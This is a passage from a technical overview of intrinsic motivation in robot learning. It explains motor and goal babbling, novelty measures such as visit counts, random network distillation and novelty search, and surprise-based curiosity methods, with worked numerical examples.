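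That early babbling helped the robot learn to reach more directly. The simulated arm moved at random for ten minutes inside a model of the womb and stored the postures in which it touched the wall. These postures tended to lie at the edges of the arm's reach. When the robot later practised small hand movements starting from them, it learned to reach along paths 7.5 per cent longer than a straight line. Without the stored postures, its paths were 49.5 per cent longer than a straight line, because its practice had clustered near the centre.

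The robot also depended a good deal on design. Law and colleagues chose the general order in which its joints became free, following the order seen in infants, and built in reflexes for grasping and pressing buttons. They ran comparisons to test the staging and the early postures but not the novelty rule, so it isn't clear how much of the speed was due to novelty.

### Movement that arises from the body

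Some controllers produce varied movement without any random numbers. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, built one that tries to increase predictive information, which is how much the past of the sensor readings reveals about their future. In its simplest form, it compares one reading s_t with the next:

PI = H(s_{t+1}) − H(s_{t+1} | s_t)

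The first term is the entropy of the next reading, which measures in bits how much the readings vary. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the next reading once the current one is known.

If a joint with four possible positions never moves, its readings have zero entropy, and the predictive information is zero. If it jumps between the positions at random, the readings have 2 bits of entropy, but each one gives no information about the next, so the predictive information is again zero. If it visits the positions in a fixed order, the readings still have 2 bits of entropy and each one determines the next, so the predictive information is 2 bits. The measure is therefore highest when movement is both varied and regular.

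A robot that keeps changing its behaviour has no fixed averages from which to calculate these terms, so Martius and colleagues estimate them over a very short moving window. At each step, the controller changes the strengths of its connections between sensors and motors to increase the estimate. This amplifies small fluctuations in the movement. A second part of the rule keeps the motors away from their limits, where they would stop responding to the sensors. Any steady pattern of movement eventually becomes unstable and gives way to another.

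An older principle, homeokinesis, leads to similar behaviour. The controller calculates how large an error in the earlier sensor reading would have caused its latest prediction error, then adjusts itself to make this reconstructed error small. For a prediction error of 0.1, the reconstructed error is 0.05 if the movement doubles any difference in the sensor reading and 0.2 if it halves it. The controller can therefore reduce the reconstructed error by responding more strongly to its sensors or by moving more predictably. Martius and colleagues show that, for a robot with a single sensor and motor, the two principles give the same equations apart from the speed of change.

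The researchers tried their controller on two simulated robots. The first, the Armband, is a ring with 18 joints, too weak to hold its round shape against gravity. Each joint had its own controller, which sensed only that joint. When the connections in the controllers were fixed, the ring hardly travelled at all. When they could change quickly enough, the joints fell into a common rhythm and the ring rolled along, climbed over an obstacle and turned back at walls. It stopped when the researchers froze the connections and set off again when they let them change. Nobody had programmed the joints to cooperate, and they influenced one another only through the body they shared and its contact with the ground.

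Martius and colleagues tested the second robot, a humanoid with 17 joints, in four settings: lying on flat ground, hanging from an elastic cord, holding on to a high bar and sitting in a narrow pit. In each setting, it moved for 40 minutes from each of three starting poses, always beginning with the same connections. The connections that developed were similar within a setting and different between settings, most of all in the pit. Over short periods, a few coordinated patterns made up most of the movement, and over longer periods one pattern replaced another. The robot thus concentrated on movements that its body and surroundings made easy instead of trying all combinations of 17 joint angles.

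This work did not test whether such movement helps a robot learn a task. Schumacher and colleagues tested this with a related rule called differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), which strengthens connections between muscles whose lengths change one after the other. For example, bending the elbow shortens one muscle and stretches the opposing one. DEP amplifies this pattern, so the muscles begin to work together instead of cancelling each other out.

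To isolate the problem of many muscles, the researchers gave a simulated two-motor arm 600 commands instead of two, with each motor following the average of 300. With white, pink or red noise, the hand covered less of its reachable area as the number of commands grew, even though the researchers had tuned the noise for each case. With DEP, the hand covered the whole area in every case.

DEP also helped with learning, though more on some tasks than others. Adding its commands to the policy's produced chaotic movement, so Schumacher and colleagues alternated control between the two. On a simulated human arm with 50 muscles, the success rate averaged over training was 0.82 with DEP and 0.65 without it. On an ostrich's neck with 52 muscles, the rates were 0.90 and 0.88. The clearest benefit was for a simulated human rewarded only for jumping above a certain height, which never earned any reward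 without DEP. DEP remains a standard of comparison and is among the methods that *MSK-Bench* (2026) tests on full-body muscle models.

### Goal babbling

Random commands also cover outcomes unevenly because of the shape of the body. If a flat arm has 15 equal links and joints that can turn all the way round, setting every joint at random points each link in a random direction. The hand's position is then the sum of 15 random steps, which mostly cancel out, as with independent noise. Its typical distance from the base is 1/√15 of the arm's length, or about 26 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of random postures put the hand more than halfway out, although that region is three quarters of the area it can reach. With 30 joints, fewer than one posture in a thousand puts it that far out.

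The arm's 15 joint angles also determine only two coordinates of the hand, so many postures put the hand in the same place. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) compares learning these redundant postures to learning ten ways to push a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions.

In goal babbling, the robot picks an outcome at random and looks for a command that produces it. In Baranes and Oudeyer's arm experiments, an outcome is a position for the hand. The robot uses its records of similar postures to estimate which small joint movements will bring the hand closer. If the hand moves somewhere unexpected, the robot makes a series of small random movements around its current posture, adds the results to its records and continues toward the goal. After it arrives or gives up, it picks another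 position. The robot never has to learn about most of its postures, because it needs only one good way of reaching each position.

Baranes and Oudeyer compared this method with motor babbling on simulated arms, repeating each experiment 15 times. They tested each arm on 100 reachable positions and measured how far the hand ended up from each target. When nearly all the goals were within reach, a 15-joint arm learned to reach significantly better by pursuing random goals than by making random joint movements.

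In a harder version, the arm made 200,000 small movements and could reach less than a ninth of the area from which its goals were drawn. With 15 or 30 joints, random goals still worked better than motor babbling. With seven joints, motor babbling was ahead after 25,000 movements, and random goals caught up only at the end. A seven-joint arm has fewer redundant postures, so goal babbling offers less benefit, and the robot wasted many attempts on positions it could never reach. Choosing goals by how much the robot was improving at them gave the best results with all three arms. With 15 joints, this method's advantage over the others was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

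When the area of possible goals was 400 or 900 times as large as the area the robot could reach, motor babbling did better than choosing goals by how much the robot was improving at them. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still has to define the rough range of outcomes. A person also has to specify the kind of outcome, here a hand position, because the method does not invent new kinds of goal.

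These comparisons were all done in simulation. Baranes and Oudeyer also tried their method on a real eight-joint arm whose cheap motors had an average error of 20 per cent per movement, but they assessed the results only qualitatively. Rayyes (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications*, explains that few methods of this kind have been used on real robots because they need so many trials, and recommends combining goal babbling with replay of stored experience. A failed attempt is then still useful, because if the robot aimed for the tin and hit the sponge, the learning program can treat it as a successful reach for the sponge.

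Goal babbling may also be closer than motor babbling to what infants do. Rayyes cites evidence that newborns make goal-directed movements within days of birth. According to *Goal-related feedback guides motor exploration and redundancy resolution*, the psychologist Jean Piaget had earlier thought that infants first move at random and act purposefully only once they have learned how their bodies work. Many motor-babbling programs follow his view.

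### Variety that teaches nothing new

All these methods can keep producing variety after it has stopped being useful. An arm driven by pink noise above an empty table takes a different path every time, but after an hour there may be little left to learn about moving through empty air. Similarly, in Baranes and Oudeyer's experiments, a robot that drew its goals at random kept selecting positions it could already reach well.

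Predictive information measures how regular the sensor readings are, not whether the robot has seen the pattern before, so it does not solve the problem. The joint that visits four positions in order scores 2 bits on both its first round and its thousandth. Martius and colleagues do not call the changes in their controller "learning", since "actually nothing is learnt". Under the iCub's novelty rule, an event that keeps recurring does lose its excitation, and the robot turns to something else. But the rule treats any new event as interesting, whether or not there is anything to learn from it.

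## Novelty as a learning signal

The iCub's novelty rule sent the robot towards any new event. In everyday speech, a new event can be one that the robot has never encountered or one that it did not expect at that moment. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes the two. An observation is novel if nothing in the agent's memory is close enough to it, and surprising if it differs from the agent's expectation, which is usually about a particular moment. Novelty mainly helps an agent form memories of new things, while surprise mainly helps it improve its predictions.

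### Familiar but unexpected, new but expected

Suppose the arm has seen the sponge a thousand times, always at the left edge of the table, and today finds it inside the tin. The sponge's position is a surprise, though the sponge itself is not novel. By this test, some of what neuroscientists call novelty is really surprise. In one common type of experiment, a cow's moo interrupts a series of identical tones, and researchers call part of the listener's brain response the "novelty P3". Barto and colleagues object that all the listeners had heard a cow before. They allow for unclear cases. If a brain stores "sponge in tin" as a single item, that combination may be missing from memory and therefore novel too.

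Examples of novelty without surprise are harder to construct. Barto and colleagues suspect that novelty may always bring surprise, because an agent that is constantly making predictions will have predicted something other than the new object. *Surprise and novelty in the brain* (Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. A person watches a red square and a red circle alternate many times, until the pattern changes to a blue square and a blue triangle. When the blue square appears for the second time, the person expects the blue triangle, which is still novel because they have seen it only once.

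Reichardt, Simor and Polner (2022), in *Expectation of irrelevant novel stimuli has no consistent effect on recognition memory*, used cues to tell people that a new picture was coming. In four studies, people remembered these pictures no better than unexpected new ones. A brain-imaging study, *Striatal and midbrain connectivity with the hippocampus selectively boosts memory*, varied novelty and expectedness independently and found areas in the midbrain that responded more to unexpected items, whether new or familiar. By contrast, Modirshanechi and colleagues describe neurons in the visual cortex of mice that respond strongly to new images but not to familiar images that break a predictable sequence.

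Barto and colleagues discuss animals that learn to press a bar when the only result is that a light comes on. Switching a light off rewards animals about as well as switching it on. Nothing new appears when a light goes out, so Barto and colleagues conclude that the animals respond to the unexpected change. Their argument rules out the novelty of the light as the whole explanation. It shows less convincingly that surprise is the reward, because an animal that has pressed the bar fifty times should expect the light to go out. The animals might also like having an effect on their surroundings.

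### New pictures against unexpected places

Caligiore, Mustile and colleagues (2015), in *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, compared the two signals in 24 adults. Participants looked freely at a screen with two identical red discs. When an eye tracker detected that they were looking at a disc, an image appeared for two seconds. One disc always produced a plain blue rectangle, and the other produced a different photograph of an animal or object each time. The researchers counted how often people chose each disc in 50 looks, and afterwards asked whether they had understood what the discs did.

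| Choice between the two discs | People who understood | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle in a random place or in a fixed place | 24.5 vs 25.5 | 18.6 vs 31.4 |
| New photograph or rectangle, both in a fixed place | 33.4 vs 16.6 | 27.3 vs 22.7 |
| New photograph in a fixed place or rectangle in a random place | 35.0 vs 15.0 | 33.3 vs 16.7 |

The only statistically significant preferences were the two for photographs among people who understood the discs. Neither group on average favoured the rectangle that kept appearing in unpredictable places, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

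The result supports novelty over surprise, but two features of the design weaken the evidence. No disc produced the same photograph every time, which matters because a photograph of an animal is more interesting than a blue rectangle even on a second viewing. The random positions were also impossible to learn to predict, and Caligiore and colleagues suggest that people may care about improving their predictions rather than about being wrong.

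*Novelty is not surprise* (Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives novelty and surprise different roles in learning. Participants chose actions to find their way through a sequence of images. In the model fitted to their choices, novelty drew people towards rarely seen images, and when the rules changed, surprise made them revise their earlier learning more quickly.

### Counting visits

The simplest way to compute novelty is to count. If the agent can list all the states it might be in, it keeps a tally N for each and pays itself a bonus that shrinks as N grows. Researchers have used both 1/N and 1/√N. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a measure based on frequency instead, the negative logarithm of the share of all observations that a state accounts for. Suppose the arm has made 100 observations in four states:

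| Where the gripper is | Visits N | 1/√N | −log₂(N/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the block | 81 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| At the ball | 16 | 0.25 | 2.64 |
| At the sponge | 2 | 0.71 | 5.64 |
| At the tin | 1 | 1.00 | 6.64 |

Both measures rank the states in the same order, but they change differently over time. If the arm ignores the ball for the next 100 observations, the ball's share falls from 16 to 8 per cent, and its frequency-based novelty rises from 2.64 to 3.64. Its count is still 16, so the count-based bonus stays at 0.25. The logarithm would be infinite for an unvisited state, so researchers add small constants to the counts.

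Barto and colleagues object to equating novelty with low probability. An event that happened once and made a vivid impression is improbable, but it would be familiar if it happened again. This is a fair point about the meaning of "novelty", but it matters less for exploration, because an agent usually has more to learn in a state it has visited only once than in one it has visited 81 times.

With a bonus of this kind, the learning algorithm also assigns value to the steps that lead towards the bonus. If the tin gives a bonus of 1.00, moving the gripper halfway to the tin gains value too. The arm therefore learns to head for rarely visited states, whereas an arm driven by pink noise reaches them only by drifting.

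### When no state ever repeats

Counting states fails for a robot with a camera because small changes in light or position make every image slightly different. Nearly every count is 1, so everything looks equally new. One remedy is grouping similar states before counting. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method by Tang and colleagues that converts each state into a short hash code and counts the codes. A robot arm could do this by rounding its joint angles to the nearest ten degrees. Tang and colleagues used such counts in Atari games and continuous control tasks.

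Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, instead derive a count from a density model, which estimates how probable each observation is, given everything the agent has seen. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives an image before training on it, and ρ′ the probability immediately afterwards. If the model were simply counting, with N sightings of the image among n observations, these would be

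ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If training raises the probability of an image from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94 and the bonus 1/√N is 0.72. If training raises it from 0.02 to 0.021, the pseudo-count is 19.6 and the bonus is 0.23. A familiar image changes the model very little, so its bonus is small. An image that the agent has never seen can still have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles earlier ones.

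According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the theory behind pseudo-counts requires that training on an image never make that image less probable, and that the model's learning rate fall over time. A model with a constant learning rate adjusts almost as much the thousandth time it is trained on an image as the hundredth, so its pseudo-counts stop growing.

An agent can also measure novelty as distance, without using probabilities. It stores past states as lists of numbers and scores a new state by its average distance from the k nearest stored states. If k = 3 and the three nearest stored positions of the gripper are 1, 2 and 6 centimetres from its present one, the novelty is 3 centimetres. Averaging over several neighbours makes the score depend less on any single stored state, but the memory grows and the agent must search it for every new state.

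### Random network distillation

Random network distillation stores its memory in the weights of a neural network. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, built it to be cheap enough for agents that process billions of images. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change. It converts each image into a list of numbers that have no meaning but are always the same for the same image. The predictor network receives the same image and learns to produce the target's numbers. The novelty of the image x is the remaining error,

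novelty(x) = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

Suppose the target converts an image of the open tin into the numbers 0.8 and −0.3. The first time the arm opens the tin, the predictor produces 0.1 and 0.2, so the novelty is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. After training on several such images, it produces 0.7 and −0.2, and the novelty falls to 0.02. If the arm encounters a glass jar for the first time, the predictor probably makes a large error because it has not been trained on images of jars.

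Although this score is a prediction error, it measures novelty by Barto and colleagues' test. The predictor is trained to match the target's output for the current image, not to forecast what happens next, and its error depends on whether similar images occurred in training. Burda and colleagues chose the method for the same reason. A forecast can fail because the future is random or the model is too simple, however much data the agent has. The target's output is deterministic, and a predictor of the same design can match it, so most of the remaining error comes from too little training on similar images. However, an endless supply of random images can still look new.

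The images must be scaled because the target's frozen weights cannot adapt to them. Burda and colleagues shift and rescale every input using running averages from the agent's experience, and cut off values beyond five standard deviations. Without this step, the target may give nearly the same output for every image. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary, since raw errors differ greatly between environments and stages of training.

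Prediction error would fail to measure novelty if the predictor learned to copy the target even on images it had never seen. Burda and colleagues tested for this on handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many images of zeros and varying numbers of images of another digit, then measured the error on unseen examples of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, as a measure of novelty should.

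More recent work shows that the objection was partly right. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on points arranged in a ring. Novelty scores were high in some regions outside the ring, but in the middle, where there was no training data, they were about as low as on the ring itself. A random network's output tends to vary smoothly with its input, so a predictor trained on points all around a gap can also approximate the output inside it.

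Jeong and colleagues replace the target network with random waves whose typical wavelength depends on a setting α. Two inputs at distance d then have target values with a correlation of

exp(−d² / 2α²)

With α = 1, target values at inputs one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, so the predictor can use one to estimate the other. With α = 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.0003, too low for the predictor to do this. The new targets improved novelty detection and learning in Atari games and simulated robotic manipulation. A designer still has to choose α, and too small a value would make a state look new even if the agent had already visited states very close to it.

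Another weakness is that both networks are random before training, so their initial disagreement varies by chance between images, and some unvisited states start with a larger bonus than others. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reduces this variation by using several random targets instead of one. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also uses many random functions, and adds techniques that keep the networks able to learn as the bonus changes. Both additions mattered in its experiments. The paper still describes the original method as strong, because it combines a usable measure of ignorance with a value function that accounts for future novelty.

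### Two memories in Never Give Up

All these scores compare a state with the agent's whole past. *Never Give Up* (2020) added a memory that the agent empties before each episode, which is one attempt at a task from start to finish. During the episode, the agent stores a description of every state and compares each new description with the nearest stored ones. Each close match adds to a soft count, and the episodic reward is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that count.

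For novelty over the agent's lifetime, the method uses random network distillation. It converts the predictor's error into a multiplier α, which is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds its running average. The complete intrinsic reward is

r_int = r_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The multiplier therefore lies between 1 and 5. Suppose r_episode is 1 for something the arm has not yet done in this episode and 0.3 for something it has done several times. Suppose also that α is 1 for the familiar block and 2.5 for the inside of the tin, which the arm had never seen before today.

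| What the arm does | r_episode | Multiplier | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the block for the first time this episode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Goes on pushing the block | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Opens the tin for the first time | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Goes on looking into the tin | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2.8 |

The last column shows why the method multiplies the two parts. If it added them, the arm would get a reward of 2.8 for staring into the tin and only 2 for going back to the block, so it would stay at the tin until the tin's lifetime novelty wore off. With multiplication, the reward for staring is smaller than the reward for moving on. The episodic part thus keeps the agent from lingering at one new place. The lifetime part keeps it from making the same tour in every episode, because the reward for a place it has never reached is up to five times the reward for a familiar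 one.

The method also trains a single network to learn a range of policies, from one that ignores novelty to others that pursue it strongly, so it does not need one fixed weight for the intrinsic reward. The agent can use the exploratory policies to gather experience for the rest.

### Novelty search

Novelty can also be measured over entire behaviours rather than single states. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) applies this idea to evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of robot controllers, select some of them and make slightly altered copies. Such an algorithm normally selects the controllers that come closest to a goal. The paper's method, novelty search, ignores the goal and selects the controllers whose behaviour differs most from what others have done.

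The designer first chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up. After each trial, the algorithm compares the result with the rest of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on combining novelty search with goals, gives the usual score, called sparseness:

sparseness(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i)

Here μ_1 to μ_k are the k behaviours most similar to x. The algorithm copies the controllers with the highest scores and adds behaviours that are new enough to the archive. Without the archive, a behaviour that had disappeared from the population could later score as new again.

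The method is meant for deceptive problems, in which moving towards the goal leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley compare them to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the fingers pull outwards and releases them only if they first push further in. A maze can be deceptive in the same way. Suppose one simulated robot stops in a dead end 1 metre from the goal, behind a wall, and another stops 4 metres away in an unexplored corridor. An algorithm that selects for closeness to the goal favours the robot in the dead end. If the archive already contains stops 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from that spot, the sparseness there is 0.2 metres. If the nearest stops to the other robot are 2, 3 and 4 metres away, its sparseness is 3 metres, so novelty search favours it.

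In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search solved a deceptive maze in significantly fewer trials than selection for closeness to the goal. In harder mazes, novelty search nearly always succeeded and selection for closeness nearly always failed. Novelty search also produced simulated two-legged robots that walked further than those selected for distance. These results changed how researchers thought about goals in evolutionary computation, but the results depend on the goal measure. Someone who already knew the maze could avoid the deception by rewarding progress along the correct path. Lehman and Stanley answer that, for ambitious goals, nobody knows the correct path in advance.

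Lehman and Stanley do not claim that novelty search solves every problem, and *NOVELEAT* notes that it works poorly in large search spaces. In a maze, looking for new places to stop can eventually lead to the goal because the number of places is limited, but a robot hand can keep finding new postures endlessly without ever opening a tin.

Later work on robots has mostly treated novelty as one signal among several. In *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli*, Valencia, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained robots from camera images in simulation and on real hardware. Their program compresses each image into 200 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar, so the robot receives a novelty reward. A separate model predicts the next compressed image, and the robot receives a surprise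 reward based on the prediction error. For a robot gripper, a joint arrangement it has never adopted is novel, while a familiar arrangement that appears after the wrong command is surprising. The complete method performed better than earlier image-based ones, but this comparison does not show how much novelty contributed.

*Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses random network distillation to warn of novel states while training a policy that turns images and written instructions into robot movements. It flags states whose novelty score is more than 1.28 standard deviations above average, or roughly the most novel tenth. It caps each score before updating the average, so that a burst of new states cannot raise the threshold used to detect them.

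### Which differences count

Every method in this section depends on a choice of features. If the arm compares raw images, a passing cloud changes every pixel and makes the whole table look new. If it records only the position of its gripper, it cannot tell an open tin from a closed one. People and animals make such choices too. As Modirshanechi and colleagues point out, a familiar picture with altered contrast is, strictly speaking, a new stimulus, but a viewer who cares only about what the picture shows may treat it as familiar.

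Never Give Up learns its features by training a network to predict which action the agent took between two successive observations. The network must represent what the action changed, such as the position of a gripper, but it can ignore changes the agent didn't cause, such as a moving cloud. The paper tests this in the Random Disco Maze, where the walls change colour at random at every step. Agents with these learned features explored far more of the maze than agents that used features from an untrained network.

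With this remedy, the features may leave out things that the arm should investigate. Until the arm has learned to move the lid of the tin, for example, the network cannot use the lid's position to infer which action the arm took, so the features may not include it. Hand-chosen features avoid this problem, but they limit the agent to differences that the designer thought of.

### Fading rewards and lost frontiers

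A novelty reward shrinks as a state becomes familiar. Burda and colleagues saw this in agents that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge without access to the score. The agents raised their scores by picking up keys and other objects while doing so was new, but had no reason to continue once it became repetitive. A shrinking reward is useful if the agent has learned all it can from a place, but a workshop can become familiar before the agent has learned to use the tools.

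Frequency-based novelty partly solves the problem of fading rewards, since a neglected state slowly becomes novel again. The episodic memory in Never Give Up restores the reward faster because it starts each episode empty. Since the lifetime multiplier also never falls below 1, even a thoroughly familiar place gives the agent some reward once per episode.

Fading bonuses can also cut an agent off from places it has not finished exploring. Suppose a wheeled robot starts between two long corridors. It explores the first 12 metres of the left corridor until the bonus there is almost zero, then happens to turn right and follows fresh bonuses to the far end. To reach the unexplored part of the left corridor, it must now cross 12 metres that offer almost no bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9 per metre, a bonus of 1 at the end of that stretch is worth only 0.28 at the entrance. Training in the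 right corridor may also have overwritten what the policy had learned about the left one.

The episodic memory helps here too, because the robot is rewarded for the first 12 metres again in every episode, which leads it back to the edge of the area it has explored. A more direct solution, used by the algorithm Go-Explore, is to store the places the agent has reached, return to a promising one and only then start exploring. Returning is easy in a simulator that can reload a saved state, but a physical robot has to drive there and needs a policy that can still reach the place.

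An agent may also fail to explore a frontier if it treats the end of an attempt as the end of all reward. If a difficult jump leads to a secret room but usually ends the game, an agent that counts novelty only within one game will avoid the jump. Burda and colleagues therefore let the agent count possible novelty in later games, while counting points only until the current game ends. They estimate the two kinds of future reward separately and add them. When agents were trained without the game's points, those that counted novelty across games explored more rooms than those that counted it only within one game.

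Burda and colleagues conclude that their novelty bonus can handle local decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that link decisions far apart in time. Their example is the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player must leave two easier doors shut and save the keys. Their agent rarely found this strategy, because opening an easy door earns points at once and the novelty bonus for keeping a key was too small to outweigh them.

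## Surprise as a learning signal

The arm's novelty bonus for the ball runs out once it has seen the ball often enough, even if it still can't predict where the ball will roll. A reward for surprise can last as long as those predictions are wrong. But Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that different studies use the word "surprise" for different quantities. The choice matters for exploration because an agent that seeks one kind of surprise may watch a tossed coin forever, while one that seeks another soon stops watching.

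### Three quantities called surprise

Prediction error is the difference between what an agent predicted and what it observed. If the arm predicts that the ball will roll 20 centimetres and it rolls 50, the error is 30 centimetres. Theories of animal learning have long relied on such errors. Barto and colleagues describe an effect called Kamin blocking. An animal that already expects a puff of air after a tone fails to learn that a light shown together with the tone also predicts the puff. The Rescorla–Wagner model explains this with the rule

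ΔV = k(λ − V)

Here V is how strongly the signals present predict the puff, λ is the value at which V levels off, and k sets the speed of learning. With λ = 1 and k = 0.3, the tone's strength rises from 0 to 0.3 on the first trial and to 0.51 on the second. Once the tone's strength has reached 1, the error is zero, so the light gains no strength. The error drives learning in this model but gives the animal no reason to look for surprising events. Curiosity algorithms add that reason by using surprise as a reward.

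The improbability of an observation o is −log₂ p(o), where p(o) is the probability the agent assigned to it beforehand. An observation with a probability of one half has an improbability of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. Improbability takes the agent's confidence into account, so an error of 30 centimetres is not especially improbable if the arm's model allows for the ball rolling anywhere between 0 and 60 centimetres.

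Information gain is the change in the agent's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, whose theory Barto and colleagues review, call it Bayesian surprise. They measure how far the agent's beliefs after the observation (the posterior) diverge from its beliefs before it (the prior):

D_KL(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ_M P(M | o) log [ P(M | o) / P(M) ]

M stands for each model of the world that the agent considers possible. If the observation changes none of the probabilities, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the information gain is zero. Barto and colleagues also point out that a prediction error comes before learning and drives it, whereas information gain results from learning, so the agent can calculate it only after updating its beliefs.

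### The three measures applied to a coin

Suppose an agent watches someone toss a coin and does not know the coin's probability of landing heads. A Beta distribution can describe the agent's beliefs about that probability. Under Beta(1,1), every value is equally likely. Each head adds 1 to the first number and each tail adds 1 to the second, so an agent that starts at Beta(1,1) and sees 49 heads and 49 tails ends at Beta(50,50). The probability it assigns to heads on the next toss is the first number divided by the sum of both.

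In the table, heads counts as 1 and tails as 0 for the prediction error. Information gain is in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats).

| Beliefs before the toss | Result | Squared prediction error | Improbability | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | Heads | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.193 nats |
| Beta(50,50) | Heads | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.005 nats |
| Beta(9,1) | Heads | 0.01 | 0.15 bits | 0.005 nats |
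| Beta(9,1) | Tails | 0.81 | 3.32 bits | 0.374 nats |

The first two rows show an agent that considers the coin fair on average. Each toss has an improbability of 1 bit and the same prediction error, however long the agent has been watching. Information gain falls by a factor of nearly 40, because a single toss hardly changes beliefs already based on 98 others. In a real sequence, the agent's beliefs fluctuate a little. After a first head, the agent gives heads a probability of two thirds, so another head would have an improbability of 0.58 bits and a tail 1.58. With more tosses, the improbability settles at about 1 bit per toss.

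In the last two rows, the agent has seen eight heads and no tails. A tail is now both improbable and informative, since it rules out a coin that always lands heads. The three measures therefore often agree about a single striking event. They differ when an agent keeps watching something random, which is why a reward based on error or improbability can trap it.

Most practical methods use prediction error or an approximation to information gain, because calculating information gain exactly requires the agent to track its beliefs about every possible model. Two numbers can represent its beliefs about how often a coin lands heads, but a neural network that predicts camera images has far too many adjustable weights for an exact calculation.

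### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses the prediction error of a single model. Its Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts a short list of features instead of raw pixels. If it predicted pixels, an agent whose camera faced a tree in a breeze could not predict the position of every leaf. The error would stay high, and the agent would keep watching leaves that have no effect on it.

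The module takes in the current image s_t, the action a_t and the next image s_{t+1}. An encoder network turns each image into features φ(s). An inverse model, like the one in Never Give Up, uses the features of both images to guess which action the agent took. A forward model receives only the current features and the action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s_{t+1}). The reward is the forward model's error,

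r_int = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where η sets the scale. Suppose two features track the position of the ball. If the forward model predicts 0.2 and 0.1 after a push, and the encoder then gives 0.6 and 0.4, the squared distance is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. With η = 1, the reward is 0.125.

Training updates all the parts together. The encoder and the inverse model learn to identify actions more accurately, the forward model learns to reduce its error, and the policy learns to collect more reward. The policy and the forward model therefore work against each other, because the policy comes to favor pushes that the forward model predicts badly, and the forward model learns from those pushes until they no longer bring a reward.

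The inverse model keeps the leaves from affecting the reward, but it filters out randomness less well when the agent causes it, for instance by throwing dice, because the result then depends partly on the agent's action.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a first-person game with nine rooms that rewarded only finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, an agent without curiosity never learned to find it, while the curious agent always succeeded. The researchers then replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise. The curious agent still achieved a perfect score, but a version that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. From 350 steps away, the pixel version never succeeded, and the full module achieved a perfect score in about two thirds of its runs. Each method had only three runs, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the differences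 were large.

Prediction error can also vanish too early. One agent trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, then continued training on the third level, where it met an obstacle it could not pass. It could already predict everything before the obstacle, so its reward fell to almost zero and its policy got worse.

### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, replace the error of one model with the disagreement among five. Each model f_k takes the features of the current observation and an action, and predicts the features of the next observation. The models start with different random weights and train on different random samples of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions,

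r_int = (1/K) Σ_k ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where K is the number of models and f̄ is their average prediction. If the five models predict that the ball will roll 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 centimetres, the average is 30 and the variance is 200. After more pushes they might predict 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32, and the variance would be 2. All the models train to reduce their own errors, while the policy trains to find actions on which they disagree.

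If the distance varies at random, all five models eventually predict the average, so the reward disappears even though each still makes errors. Comparing the sizes of the models' errors would not work as well, because models that disagree can have equal errors. When the ball rolls 30 centimetres, for example, models that predicted 20 and 40 are both off by 10. Pathak and colleagues tried a reward based on the variance of the errors, and it led to much worse exploration in Atari games.

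The formula does not include the actual outcome, so the arm can calculate the reward before it moves. It can also calculate how the reward would change if it pushed slightly further left or at a different angle, and adjust its policy to increase the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the arm has to try the push and gets only a score. This is much like the difference between error-based and reward-based learning in people.

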